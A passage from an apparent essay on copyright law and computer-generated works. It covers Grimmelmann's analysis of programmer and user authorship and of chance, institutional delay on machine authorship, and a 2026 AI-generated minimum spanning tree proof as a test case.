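The remaining two differences are harder to dismiss. One is that a program has both a programmer and a user. Grimmelmann treats this as an ordinary case of one person building on another's work, and counts six possible legal outcomes. If a program shows the same fireworks whenever someone presses the space bar, its programmer is the author of the display. If a composer writes a quartet in notation software, she is the author. The two people may instead own separate parts or share the whole, and the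 second may get no copyright in an unauthorised reworking of the first's work. Finally, nobody may own the result, as when someone opens a word processor and prints a blank page. A court has to look at the particular program, input and result to choose among these outcomes.

The other difficult difference between the cases is the role of chance. A game that appeared in 1792, doubtfully attributed to Mozart, let players assemble minuets by rolling dice, and a phone app now does the same at a tap. Grimmelmann thinks a composer who invents her own dice scheme and rolls for the notes can be the author of the tune, because she devised the process and nobody else has a competing claim. Her copyright also restricts the public very little, because anyone who likes the idea can roll again and get a different tune.

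He admits that this convenient answer breaks down when one person designs the game and another rolls the dice. The same problem arises when a composer lends a friend a program for writing tunes, and CONTU's reasoning could not resolve it. But he points out that nobody ever proposed the dice as the author, and he thinks people propose a program only because computers are new.

If he is right, the law has always faced this question, so the charge of lag is somewhat weaker, and the arguments had little reason to change over the fifty years that Hedrick reviewed. His view would also explain how the examiners of 1965 asked such a good question with so little experience of computers.

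Grimmelmann's argument is weaker on how much work may belong to nobody. His example of such work was a blank page, but by 2026 the category may include a good deal of commercial software. That is a reason for a legislature to pay attention, even if courts need no new doctrine. Grimmelmann did notice that chance and rules had gone from "literally parlor games" to being everywhere. He did not think this justified a special rule, because one rule for all computer-generated works would treat the composer and the person tapping an app alike. Section 9(3) is narrower than that, since it applies only where no human is the author, but it does treat a costly forecasting system and a one-line prompt alike.

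In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Ginsburg and Budiardjo start from a similar position. They describe even advanced machines as "faithful agents" of the people who design or use them, and think the question is which of those people can claim authorship. But they accept that sometimes neither the designer nor the user has done enough to be an author, which leaves the work "authorless". On their account, ordinary copyright law already has a category for the kind of work that Parliament thought needed a special owner.

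Grimmelmann leaves open the possibility of machine authors, but he expects that society would first have to decide to treat such machines as persons for other purposes, and that copyright would then follow. Events so far support him. Pandit found everything he needed for a copyright except a legally acceptable author, and he rejected the machine because it had no legal personality. In *AI and Authorship*, teaching notes written after generative AI became popular, Grimmelmann still says that naming the computer as author is a bad answer to questions that depend on the facts of each case.

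### Whether waiting was sensible

Waiting to write a rule was probably reasonable for most of the period. Samuelson's description of computer authorship in the 1980s as a "toy problem" seems fair, and people with valuable output, such as the makers of chip-design software, could settle ownership by contract. A rule written then would have had to rely on examples like OTA's imaginary "Minstrel", a program that slowly learned one composer's taste. Such a rule might have worked no better than section 9(3) does for an image generator with a hundred million users.

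Refusal is also fairly easy to reverse. A legislature that has refused protection can start granting it to new works at any time, whereas withdrawing protection may disappoint people who invested because of it. Collingridge recommended reversible decisions, and the human authorship requirement is one, at least if the US Constitution does not itself demand a human author.

The case for waiting is weaker if nobody checks whether the reasons for it still apply. It is also unclear how to tell when to stop waiting. The Copyright Office learned that the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn* came from Midjourney only after registering the work, although its staff had predicted such registrations 57 years earlier. The Office then moved quickly, so the late discovery did little damage.

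Some delays burdened individual applicants and had nothing to do with prudence. Thaler waited two years in India for a hearing date, during which the law did not change and nobody was waiting for evidence. An institution that is waiting for evidence should be able to say what evidence it wants.

### A theorem in November 2026

The descriptions of computers on which some of these institutions relied now look very dated. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), posted on 23 November 2026, presents a solution to a famous problem. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. The paper's method finds it without using chance, in a time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

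Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method was extremely close to this speed, and that one using random choices had already reached it. Closing the remaining gap had been a major open problem for decades, and the wife of Aaronson, a computer scientist, spent about two years on it. He quotes the three researchers who closed it as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", a model called 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

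CONTU wrote that a computer performs only in the way a person directs it to. Nobody could have directed Astra to this solution, because nobody knew it. CONTU also wrote that a human must activate the machine directly or indirectly, which is still true, but only because somebody typed the request. WIPO's staff thought it unquestionable that people contribute creatively to what a computer produces, but they contribute little when their intervention is "minimal". John McCarthy advised CONTU that machines could in principle be creative, and his view has held up much better.

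The 1965 question of whether a person or a machine had "conceived and executed" a work also does not fit here, because the model conceived the main ideas and people did at least part of the work of presenting them.

Yet the paper creates little difficulty for copyright, which does not protect ideas and so leaves anyone free to use the algorithm, whether a person or a model discovered it. Copyright does cover the sentences and diagrams that explain the algorithm, and the researchers can claim authorship of whatever they wrote themselves. An artist who accepts a picture from an image generator has a weaker claim to authorship, because the machine supplies the expression.

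*Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (July 2026) sharpens the contrast. It credits ChatGPT with a smaller part in the mathematics. ChatGPT refined one method's running-time analysis and helped develop the proofs of two other theorems. The researchers also used it to improve the language throughout, and they take full responsibility for the result. A mathematician would say people contributed more to this paper. For copyright, the language editing matters more than the help with the mathematics, but light editing would leave the researchers' claim to the text almost unaffected.

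Under some theories of authorship, the November paper does not make Astra an author. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, argues that authorship depends on agency, responsibility and expression as well as output. On that view, the researchers have a good claim to authorship because they checked the proof and will answer for any mistake in it. But Moruzzi's claim that AI systems lack those qualities is about today's systems, so it needs checking again when the systems change.

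The paper does not affect reasons for refusing machine authorship that don't depend on what machines can do. A model that can solve a problem open for decades still has no heirs and does not need copyright as an incentive to work. An institution that refused machine authorship because copyright exists to encourage people can therefore keep its rule.

### How far eight cases can take the argument

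The eight cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, so when these bodies agree, they may be repeating each other. CONTU cited the Copyright Office's 1965 report and Britain's Whitford Committee. OTA set out to respond to CONTU. In 2025, Millett cited the Office and CONTU as evidence of what "author" had always meant. India's clause comes from the same drafting tradition as Britain's.

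The three American judgments before 1990 may not have been fully independent, because some of the same people were involved. In 1965 an Arthur Levine headed the section of the Copyright Office that examined pictures, so Noll's application may well have gone to his staff. An Arthur Levine, very likely the same man, later became CONTU's executive director and then attended OTA's legal workshop.

The selection of cases is also skewed, because it includes only institutions that took up the question of computer authorship or had somebody bring it to them. Including countries that never considered the question would make institutions in general look slower.

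The most important limit is that copyright has a workable answer when no person contributed enough to count as an author. Blaszczyk argues in *Impossibility of Emergent Works' Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law* that without an author there is no original expression and therefore no work, so nobody can own the output as it stands. People may regret that outcome, but they can live with it because the output still exists and anyone may copy it.

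Liability for harm offers no such default. Suppose a self-driving delivery van injures a cyclist, and a court decides that the maker, the owner and the software firm each contributed too little to the accident to be liable. The cyclist then pays for the injury. If the question stayed open for thirty years, courts would keep deciding against injured people for all that time. The industrial accidents Ogburn described were a problem of this kind, since many bereaved families received nothing while the old rules lasted.
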